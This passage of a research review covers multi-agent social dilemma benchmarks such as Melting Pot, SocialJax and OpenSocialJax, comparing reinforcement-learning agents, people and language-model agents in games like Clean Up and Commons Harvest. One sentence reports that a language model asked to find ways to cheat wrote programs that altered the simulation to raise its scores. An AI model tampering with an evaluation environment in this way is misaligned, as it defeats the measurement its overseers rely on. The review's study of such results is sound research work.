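- A ranking based on results in each game separately would have stopped teams from winning on the strength of a few games. The final scenarios may also have been too similar to the practice ones, so future tests should vary more.
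- Several measures of welfare would have discouraged antisocial behavior better than the single score did.

The third lesson is to use several measures. Replacing the score with the total return of all players would create a new problem. In the river game, a lone cleaner among four free-riders ends with −3 while the others get 2 each, which raises the group's total from 0 to 5. A ranking by total return would therefore favor agents that let themselves be exploited. Evaluators need to see both an agent's own return and the strangers' returns to tell whether it cooperates without letting itself be exploited.

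The ranking stayed the same when the organisers discarded the top and bottom quarter of episodes, so a few extreme results did not decide it. They still concluded in 2024 that Melting Pot "remains an unsolved problem", because there was room for higher scores in the vast majority of scenarios. Higher scores would not have shown that the problem was solved, given how some teams got their points.

### Games without the dilemma or the strangers

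The contest at least tested agents with unfamiliar partners. DeepMind intends for researchers to rank algorithms by their results on the test scenarios, but anyone can use the substrates without running those scenarios.

*CoDreamer* (Toledo and Prorok, 2024) builds on Dreamer, a method in which an agent learns a model of its world and practises inside that model. CoDreamer adds messages between agents, both when they predict what will happen and when they choose what to do. Toledo and Prorok trained agents in four Melting Pot games, including Cooperative Mining, where a player can dig for iron alone or join others to dig for more valuable gold. They replaced the players' separate rewards with the sum of all rewards and left out the test scenarios. CoDreamer beat a version without messages, and both did far better than independent PPO learners, which never scored above 0.1 on a scale from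 0 to 1.

Giving each player the sum of all the rewards removes the dilemma. A cleaner in the river game raises the sum by 5 whatever the others do, so a player that receives the sum has no reason to defect out of greed or fear. It may still struggle to work out who should clean and when, but that is a coordination problem. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) draws the same distinction, arguing that cooperation "is only interesting when defection pays".

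Without the scenarios, the evaluation can't show whether agents depend on the partners they trained with. Toledo and Prorok state that they wanted to study cooperative performance, not how agents deal with strangers. A shared reward is a reasonable choice for their question, which is whether messages help agents predict and act together, but it would be a mistake to read their results as Melting Pot scores.

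Melting Pot's rules allow shared rewards in training. MeltingTeam's Clean Up agents learned from the group's average reward, and its prisoner's dilemma agents learned from altered payoffs that gave 3 for mutual cooperation and nothing for any other outcome. The contest then placed these agents with unfamiliar ones under the original rules, where cooperating unconditionally could lower their scores. Agents can perform very differently with unfamiliar partners than with one another, as Leibo and colleagues found when they placed their reward-sharing harvesters with six greedy bots. A study without such scenarios would have measured only how well the harvesters did with one another.

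Nobody seems to have counted how often researchers use the suite in this way. Leaving out the scenarios is not unusual. Willis and colleagues did so when they measured self-interest levels, and the Shaper paper scored its algorithm against learners trained for that study. But both studies needed the conflict between the players, and neither set out to rank algorithms by how they handle strangers. CoDreamer dropped both the conflict and the strangers, but one clear case cannot show how common that combination is.

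### One program for every player

In 2026, researchers began having language models write policies for these games as programs. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a description of Gathering or Clean Up and asked for a Python function that picks an agent's next action. The function can read the entire state of the game and call a path-search routine. All ten agents run the same function, but it takes each agent's number as an input, so it can give them different jobs. The language model rewrites the program three times, each time after it is given the results of a trial.

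Gallego compared two kinds of feedback. In some runs the model saw only the average reward per agent. In others it also saw efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, the four measures from the first Commons Harvest study. The table gives the efficiency of the programs, that is, the group's total reward per step:

| Game and model | First draft | Revised, reward only | Revised, reward and social measures |
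|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering, Claude | 1.85 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
| Gathering, Gemini | 3.71 | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| Clean Up, Claude | −1.01 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Clean Up, Gemini | 0.45 | 1.79 | 2.75 |

Totals can be negative in this version of Clean Up because each shot of the cleaning beam costs 1 point.

The social measures made little difference in Gathering but appeared to help in Clean Up. Gallego attributes this to the fact that too few cleaners can produce the same reward as too many. Suppose ten agents earn 1,000 points with five cleaners, and 600 with either two or eight. A model cannot determine from the 600 alone whether to add or remove cleaners. Sustainability falls with two cleaners because the apples run out early, while equality falls with eight because two agents eat and the rest clean.

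The programs fit this account. One program that Gemini or Claude wrote with the social measures sent more agents to clean as pollution rose. Another, from a reward-only run, allowed only four of the ten agents ever to clean. But there were only three runs of each kind, and Gemini's results in Clean Up ranged from 1.16 to 2.57 without the social measures and from 1.44 to 3.49 with them.

The programs also did far better than a Q-learning agent, which reached 0.77 in Gathering and −0.16 in Clean Up. That agent used a lookup table with a few hand-picked features and trained for 1,000 episodes, so its scores are weak evidence of how modern neural networks would do. The programs also did not face the partial information that makes these games hard for other agents.

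In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego went a step further and let a second language model, Claude Opus 4.6, redesign the instructions, feedback and helper routines that the program-writing model received. Its target was either the group's efficiency or the return of the worst-off agent. These are the mean results in Clean Up:

| Writer and target | Efficiency | Equality | Return of the worst-off agent |
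|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, original design | 1.93 | 0.17 | −159 |
| Gemini, efficiency | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini, worst-off agent | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude, original design | 0.86 | −0.02 | −151 |
| Claude, efficiency | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude, worst-off agent | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

When efficiency was the target, the programs made certain agents clean throughout the episode while others ate, and none of the four runs produced an arrangement for sharing the work. When the target was the worst-off agent, all four runs produced one. In three of them the agents took turns cleaning according to their number and the time, and in the fourth they all switched between cleaning and eating together. Targeting fairness lowered efficiency by about 1% with Gemini and about 18% with Claude. Gathering needed no separate fairness target, because all agents there face the same situation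 and an efficient division of the apples is already nearly equal.

The rota resembles the one the fishers at Alanya used, but the agents in Clean Up cannot break it as those fishers could, because one author wrote the program that all the agents run.

This is why, as Gallego acknowledges, their cooperation is not an equilibrium among selfish agents. Someone choosing one program for all five players in the river game would pick universal cleaning, which gives each player 5, over universal free-riding, which gives each 0. But universal cleaning is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches to free-riding while the other four keep cleaning gets 8 instead of 5.

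The efficiency results also fail this test. Gemini's worst-off agent averaged −211 points. It could have scored zero by standing still, provided that nobody fined it for doing so, so a selfish player in that position would refuse to run the program.

A shared program could in principle keep selfish players cooperating. If the river game repeats, for example, the program might clean only as long as everyone else has cleaned so far. A player who stopped cleaning would get 8 once and then 0 in every later round, compared with 5 per round for continuing. But this method of searching for programs doesn't favor such a condition. When all agents run the same cooperative program, nobody deviates, so a program that deters free-riders scores the same as one that tolerates them. Replacing one of the ten agents with a program that only eats apples would reveal the difference, and Melting Pot's free-rider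 scenarios already provide a similar test.

High scores can come from tampering with the game rather than playing it. When Gallego asked a language model to look for ways to cheat, it wrote programs that altered the simulation, and some of them improved both the reward and the social measures.

### Cheaper training and recorded games

Later suites address other weaknesses of Melting Pot, including slow training. *SocialJax* rebuilds nine games so that a graphics processor can run thousands of copies of each at once. A single copy of Clean Up runs at 1,100 steps per second, compared with 2,700 for the original, but 4,096 copies together run at 610,000. Across the suite, training is at least 50 times faster than in Melting Pot. A billion training steps in Coins take less than three hours, compared with about 150 or 1,300 hours in Melting Pot on the same hardware, depending on the software library.

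That speed makes it practical to repeat an experiment with many settings. *SocialJax* varies how much weight agents give to each other's rewards. In Clean Up, the group earned 1,780 when each agent gave another agent's reward half the weight of its own, but only 970 when it gave them equal weight. A fully shared reward is therefore not always the best way to train a group, perhaps because each agent has more trouble telling which of its own actions helped.

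*SocialJax* also drew a Schelling diagram for each game to check that the game is a social dilemma. The diagrams showed fear in Coins, Mushrooms, Gift Refinement and the three Harvest maps, and mainly greed in Clean Up, Coop Mining and the prisoner's dilemma. According to *SocialJax*, an agent in Coins whose partner cooperates does better to cooperate too, whereas Lerer and Peysakhovich had found the opposite in their version. The rules differ in details, but the choice of defectors may also matter. *SocialJax* used agents trained on their own rewards as defectors, and if these were worse at collecting coins, defection would look less tempting than it is, as in the invented orchard.

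Mushrooms is a similar case, since Willis and colleagues had ruled out their version under a stricter definition. So a game can count as a verified dilemma in one study but not in another.

The diagrams pair cooperators with defectors that trained separately, which gives some idea of how well cooperation withstands defection. On the open Harvest map, a single defector severely reduced everyone else's returns. On the map with two closed rooms, it took more than one defector to do this, because a defector that has stripped one room must still find its way into the other. However, the suite's comparisons between algorithms use the returns of agents that trained together, so they do not replace Melting Pot's test of agents with others they did not train with.

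*Molten Pot*, a benchmark from 2026, keeps that test and changes how agents learn. In many real settings, an agent cannot practise on other people for millions of episodes and has to learn from records of past behavior. The benchmark provides about a terabyte of recorded play from five Melting Pot substrates and 47 scenarios, with three kinds of test:

- The agent learns from recordings of one scenario and plays with the same bots.
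- It learns from all the scenarios of a substrate together and has to cope with different kinds of partner without being told which kind it faces.
- It learns from some scenarios and plays in others, where the partners behave in ways that the recordings did not include.

Four existing algorithms for learning from recorded data showed clear limits. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026), Claude Formanek of the University of Cape Town described the main weakness as a "social robustness gap", meaning that agents could earn high returns and still fail when roles changed or when partners retaliated at a different point. Suppose the recorded bots tolerated one defection and retaliated after the second. An agent could learn from them that a single defection goes unpunished, then meet a bot that retaliates after the first and lose its cooperation for the rest of the episode.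 An agent that learns by playing might discover this during training, but one that learns from recordings can discover it only if the recordings include the same mistake.

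## People and language models playing the same games

The players so far have been agents trained on a game's rewards for thousands of episodes, or programs written for the game. People and language models play these games without that training. If they have the same problems on the same kind of map, reinforcement learning can't be the only cause.

### A shared resource for five people

In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (2010), Janssen, Holahan and colleagues, including Ostrom, had people play a game much like Commons Harvest, which appeared seven years later. Five people steered avatars around a 29-by-29 grid and collected tokens worth 2 cents each. The tokens grew back at a rate that depended on their density on the grid.

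Each period lasted four minutes and began with 210 tokens, which covered a quarter of the grid. A group that raced for them would collect a few more than 210, while a group that followed the best plan could expect about 665. Under that plan, the group waits until tokens cover half the grid, keeps them at that level until shortly before the end, and then collects all that are left.

In all, 165 people in 33 groups played six periods each. They could neither talk nor punish each other for three consecutive periods. In the other three, they could chat by text before each period, fine each other during it, or both. A fine took two tokens from the target and one from the sender. Some groups had these options in the first three periods and others in the last three.

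Groups that started with neither option emptied the grid in about 90 seconds, and even faster in the second and third periods. When they could chat, they harvested more slowly and earned significantly more. A common plan was for nobody to touch the tokens for a set time. Groups that started with chat did not earn significantly less after they lost it.

Groups that gained the power to fine but not to chat collected significantly fewer tokens than before, even without counting the cost of the fines. In a survey afterwards, people who had been unable to chat said fear of retaliation was an important reason they didn't fine others. Groups with both options did well while they had them, but those that used fines earned less once both options were gone. Janssen and colleagues suspect that fining weakens an agreement. Alternatively, groups may have fined more when their agreements were already failing.

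This result does not fit the earlier experiments, in which people decided how much to harvest in each round and fines raised the harvest. A commentary on the website Cognition and Culture suggests this is because people on a grid may not know what they were fined for, since they take different amounts in different places at different times. In a standard public-goods experiment, a single number measures how much each person cooperated.

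The envious agents of 2018 did save their orchard with fines. But their fines took 50 points from the target for every point the sender lost, far harsher than two to one, and the agents had thousands of episodes to learn to connect fines with overeating. They also lacked the ability to talk to each other, which had helped people most.

People can also change the rules if the experimenter allows it. In a similar real-time game, Janssen, Menczer and Ostrom let players pay to switch from open access to private property, and half of them did. The agents in Commons Harvest could get a patch to themselves only by driving the others away.

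### Reputation in Clean Up

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) tested whether people clean the river more when others can see who is cleaning. They put 120 people into groups of five, and each group played 14 rounds of Clean Up. In seven rounds, every player had a different color, and bars on the screen showed how much each player had cleaned recently. In the remaining seven, the other players all looked alike, and people saw only their own bar. Half the groups played the anonymous rounds first.

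The researchers also trained 120 agents for each condition and tested them in groups of five. These are the averages:

| | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group return | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Turn-taking (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Territoriality (0 to 1) | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

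The returns of people and agents are not comparable because the researchers gave people longer rounds, faster-growing apples and a river that could get dirtier before growth stopped. We can, however, compare the effect of being identifiable, which raised the group's return by 25% for people and by 78% for agents.

In the experiment, anonymous groups cleaned for 85% as many steps as identifiable ones and earned 80% as much. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, a later paper on the same experiment, overstates the effect when it concludes that anonymity "destroys" human cooperation. By contrast, the selfish agents in Melting Pot earned nothing in Clean Up after a billion steps of training.

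The two conditions also differed in two ways, since players in the identifiable rounds could recognise each other and see how much everyone had cleaned. Reputation probably played a part, because people rated their concern about what others thought of their cleaning at 4.0 on a seven-point scale in the identifiable rounds and 1.8 in the anonymous ones. But the bars may also have helped people judge when the river needed another cleaner. Showing the bars without colors and in a random order would have separated the two explanations.

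### How far the trained agents matched people

The agents did not work out for themselves that a good reputation is worth having. McKee and colleagues added a motive to their reward:

reward = points from the game − α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0)

In this formula, c is a running score of the agent's own recent cleaning and c̄ is the group's average. The researchers set α at about 2.7 and β at about 0.18. If the average is 6, an agent with a score of 4 loses 2 × 2.7 = 5.4 points, while an agent with a score of 8 loses 2 × 0.18 = 0.36. The formula resembles the one for guilt and envy but compares cleaning instead of rewards.

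An agent with this motive has a reason to keep up with the others as long as it can see how much they clean. In the anonymous condition, the researchers gave agents worse information about this, by hiding the cleaning of distant agents according to the 2021 paper, or by adding noise according to the later one. Under either description, it is unsurprising that the agents cleaned less.

The later paper argues that none of the earlier methods would predict an effect of anonymity. Inequity aversion, for example, responds to how rewards are distributed, not to who gets them. But the reputation formula uses only the group's average, not anyone's identity. Anonymity affects the agents that use this formula because it hides the quantity their penalty depends on. Scrambling the rewards that inequity-averse agents observe would presumably change their behavior too.

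How the groups organised the cleaning is a better test, because nobody built that into the reward. A group could divide the river into territories or take turns. McKee and colleagues measured turn-taking by how many turns other players took in the river before the same player went in again. The score is 0 if one player takes every turn, 0.25 if two players alternate and 1 if all five rotate. Among both people and agents, identifiable groups took turns more and kept to territories less than anonymous groups did.

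The results for people and agents point in the same direction, but it is doubtful that people had a rota. If five players who clean equally often went into the river in random order, their turn-taking score would average about 0.59. The identifiable people scored 0.62, barely higher, while the agents scored 0.75. Some groups of people were more orderly, including one that scored 0.78. Groups that took turns more also earned more. In a statistical analysis, turn-taking accounted for 29% of the effect of identifiability on people's returns and 47% of its effect on agents' returns. Nobody assigned groups to take turns, however, so this does not show that turn-taking caused the gain.

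*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior* suggests that turn-taking is easier to learn than dividing the river into territories. A player in the orchard who sees a cleaner come back can expect the apples to run short soon unless someone else goes, so the right moment to clean is easy to recognize. Players would discover territories by chance only if several of them each stayed in their own part of the river for a while, which random movement rarely produces. This is a version of Leibo and colleagues' argument that the difficulty of learning a behavior matters as well as its payoff. The evidence here is indirect, because the researchers did not vary how hard either arrangement was to learn.

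However, seeing each other's actions does not always help a group of people. Janssen (2013), in *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons*, found that players with more information about each other used up a shared resource faster in the first round. Many people cooperate only as long as others do, so a bar that shows a neighbor cleaning may encourage them, while seeing a neighbor harvest may lead them to harvest faster. In the same experiment, groups that could talk found it harder to set up effective rules when they had limited information. The effect of visibility seems to depend on what players can see and whether they can discuss it.

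### Language models before 2026

A language model can play a game without first training on its rewards. Researchers describe the situation in text, and the model replies with an action. In GovSim, which Piatti and others introduced in 2024, groups of language-model agents managed a shared resource. Guo and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, note that the agents often depleted it. Mosquera and others (2025) found that language-model agents in Melting Pot tended to cooperate but had trouble working together effectively.

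The 2024 Concordia contest used dilemmas described in words, such as negotiations and collective action problems, instead of grids. The organisers found that the entries were far from cooperating reliably with unfamiliar partners, especially when an agent had to persuade others or enforce a norm. All of these results predate the models that researchers tested in 2026.

### Eight models and hidden rules

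The most detailed recent test is *OpenSocialJax*, from October 2026. Its two games, OpenCleanup and OpenHarvest, keep the dilemmas of Clean Up and Commons Harvest but hide some of the rules, so a model cannot rely on training data about the originals. Each episode has five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map with the same hidden rules.

In OpenCleanup, an agent must make its own cleaning tools by picking up two basic tools in the right order. Seven of the 16 possible orders work. Five of them clear light waste of one color each, and the other two make darker waste lighter. Tools are assigned to orders at random, which gives about 58 million possible sets of rules. In OpenHarvest, apples have five colors and three stages of ripeness. An apple's color and the stage at which someone eats it determine how many points it gives and how fast it regrows.

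Guo and colleagues tested eight models in teams of five copies. The closed models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna. The open models were Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B. At each step an agent received a text description of the squares it could see, a record of what it had found out so far, and its own notes. It could not send messages or see the others' scores. After each trial it rewrote its notes as a short list of lessons for the next one.

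In OpenCleanup, almost every team earned more in the second trial than in the first, because the agents now knew some of the tools. The gain then faded for several models. To measure how evenly the agents shared the cleaning, Guo and colleagues calculated an effective number of cleaners, 1/Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is agent i's share of the team's cleaning. If three agents do 60%, 20% and 20% of the cleaning, the effective number is 1/(0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04), or about 2.3. This number fell over the trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest, which was still learning to make the tools.

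Fewer cleaners can mean free-riding, but it can also mean a sensible division of labor. The total amount of cleaning helps to tell them apart:

- Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning nearly as much, and their returns held up or rose. This looks like specialisation.
- Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned noticeably less in later trials and earned less, which looks like free-riding.
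- Teams of GLM-5.3-Flash cleaned slightly less, but their returns fell too.

The notes from one GPT-6-Luna team show how the burden of cleaning shifted. In the second trial, one agent ate 39 apples and never fired at the waste or entered the river, while another cleared 49 squares of waste and ate nothing. Both were copies of the same model with the same instructions. The first agent wrote that staying in the orchard had worked well. An agent sees only the apples it eats itself, so it can easily credit a good harvest to its own efforts and overlook the cleaning that made it possible.

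### Every orchard ran out

No team kept the apples in OpenHarvest growing until the end of a trial. These are the average results for each model:

| Model | Share of payoffs it knew by the end | Apples eaten at the best stage | Points per apple | Return per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76% | 72% | 0.84 | 13.5 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 78% | 52% | 0.73 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 46% | 0.69 | 9.3 |
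| GPT-6-Luna | 63% | 42% | 0.66 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 37% | 0.62 | 8.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73% | 37% | 0.63 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69% | 37% | 0.61 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71% | 35% | 0.61 | 8.3 |

The orchard lasted much longer with Claude Opus 5.5, but restraint explains only part of its lead. A Claude agent ate about 16 apples per trial and the others about 14, calculated by dividing returns by points per apple. Compared with a Gemma agent, it ate roughly 18% more apples and earned 38% more from each one, so most of its advantage came from eating apples at the right stage. Restraint and timing are hard to separate completely, because an agent that waits for an apple to reach its best stage also leaves it hanging for longer.

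The orchards died even though every agent's instructions stated plainly that a patch eaten bare would produce nothing for the rest of the trial. After the first trial, one Claude agent adopted a rule of never taking the last three apples of a patch. From the third trial on, nearly all the Claude agents had concluded that holding back was not worthwhile. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do."

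Those rivals were copies of the same model, though the instructions did not mention this. Each agent treated the others' greed as fixed and chose the best reply to it, much as an independent learner does. The orchard lasted longest in the second trial and for less time in later ones. Janssen and colleagues' silent groups also used up their tokens faster after the first period, so experience without communication seems to have led both people and language models to deplete the shared resource sooner.

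### One cooperator among four other models

Guo and colleagues also ran mixed teams, in which Claude Opus 5.5 played alongside one agent each from Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6-Sol. In OpenCleanup, Claude's share of the cleaning grew over the trials, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped cleaning. The mixed team collected more apples than every team of identical agents except the all-Claude team. Claude earned far less than it had when playing with copies of itself, while the models that cleaned the least gained the most.

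Guo and colleagues' conclusion that a single cooperative agent can sustain the public good is a little too strong. In one of the three episodes, Claude's notes after the third trial record that three of the other four agents were still lightening waste and that one of them was also clearing it. The study also didn't test a mixed team without Claude, which would have shown how much the result depended on Claude.

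The cleaning is not necessarily a sacrifice either. Each agent was told that only its own apples counted, and an agent that wants apples may do best to clean the river itself if the others will not clean enough. To tell whether Claude was making a sacrifice, we would have to know how many apples it would have collected if it had stopped cleaning.

In OpenHarvest, the mixed team emptied the orchard about as fast as the weaker teams had, and Claude's return fell to the level of the others. Claude still picked apples at their most valuable stage but no longer left any to regrow. In one episode it noted that hitting the greediest rival with the beam once or twice had not stopped it. In the 2017 version of Commons Harvest, agents did protect the apples by removing rivals, but a hit there removed the victim for 25 steps instead of 12, and the agents had learned over many episodes when to fire.

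In one game, Claude could clean the river without anyone's permission, but in the other it could not stop four other players from eating the apples it left. This difference would plausibly apply to any model. However, each result comes from only three episodes per game, each with its own map and hidden rules, so the small gaps in the lower half of the table mean little.

The models also ran with different settings. DeepSeek, for example, ran without step-by-step reasoning because it otherwise reasoned at excessive length. All of the models used the same system of prompts and notes, which told agents to care about their own score. When Guo and colleagues instead told GPT-6-Luna agents to care about the whole group, teams made up entirely of these agents earned more than teams told to care only about themselves. The main results therefore show how models pursue a selfish goal in these games,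 and the models could behave differently if a user gave them a different goal.

The ban on messages may be the most important limit. Chat made the biggest difference to the people in Janssen and colleagues' experiment, and the Claude agents gave up on restraint because they expected the others to strip the patches. An agreement might change that expectation, but it is unclear whether language models would keep one.

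### From the table to the map

A quick test with a payoff table may not predict how a model will behave on a map. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test language models in four games without a map: the prisoner's dilemma; a public-goods game; the Trust Game, in which one player hands over money that the other may or may not share; and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each gain by claiming slightly less than the other. They also study mechanisms meant to sustain cooperation in these games.

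*CoopEval* appeared in April 2026, before Claude Opus 5.5 and several of the other models in *OpenSocialJax* came out, and *OpenSocialJax* includes no matrix games. So neither study shows whether a model that cooperates in a matrix game also cooperates in a game played on a map.

Other results from simple games give little reason to expect a close match. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that earlier language models were especially forgiving and did not retaliate. In the same year, Piedrahita and others reported that reasoning models become free-riders in public-goods games. In OpenCleanup, however, Claude and Gemma reasoned before acting and kept cleaning, while DeepSeek acted without reasoning first and cleaned less and less. Predictions based on the public-goods result would have been wrong about at least three of the eight models, though the comparison can't isolate the effect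 of reasoning because these are different models.

A table built from the spatial game itself does better. McKee and colleagues sorted people in Clean Up into cooperators, who cleaned for at least 76 steps in a round, and defectors, who cleaned for less. The average number of apples per person was:

| Apples for you | The other four cooperate | The other four defect |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 372 | 150 |
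| You defect | 466 | 110 |

Players have a greed motive to defect, since a lone defector gets 94 apples more than a cooperator in a fully cooperative group. They have no fear motive, since a lone cooperator does better than a defector among defectors. The game therefore has the structure of Chicken. Guo and colleagues' Schelling diagrams, described earlier, show the same pattern in OpenCleanup, but they show both motives in OpenHarvest.

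From this we would expect some agents to keep cleaning while others benefit without cleaning, and everyone to overharvest. That is roughly what happened. Cleaning continued in OpenCleanup, but fewer agents did it, and every orchard ran out of apples. In the mixed teams, Claude kept cleaning but stopped leaving apples unpicked.

These games match the prisoner's dilemma less closely than they seem to. The *OpenSocialJax* diagrams describe only how GPT-6-Luna plays. They also cannot explain why Claude earned so much more than Gemma in the same orchard, or why Qwen3.5-4B teams took 324 steps of their first trial to clear a single square of waste. A model that always chooses "cooperate" in a payoff table might not know how to clean a river in one of these games.

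A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could take the four average returns from a game such as OpenCleanup, show them to the same model as a table and ask it to choose. If the model cooperated in the table but free-rode in the game itself, it would have to be responding to something not captured in the returns, such as seeing another player already cleaning.
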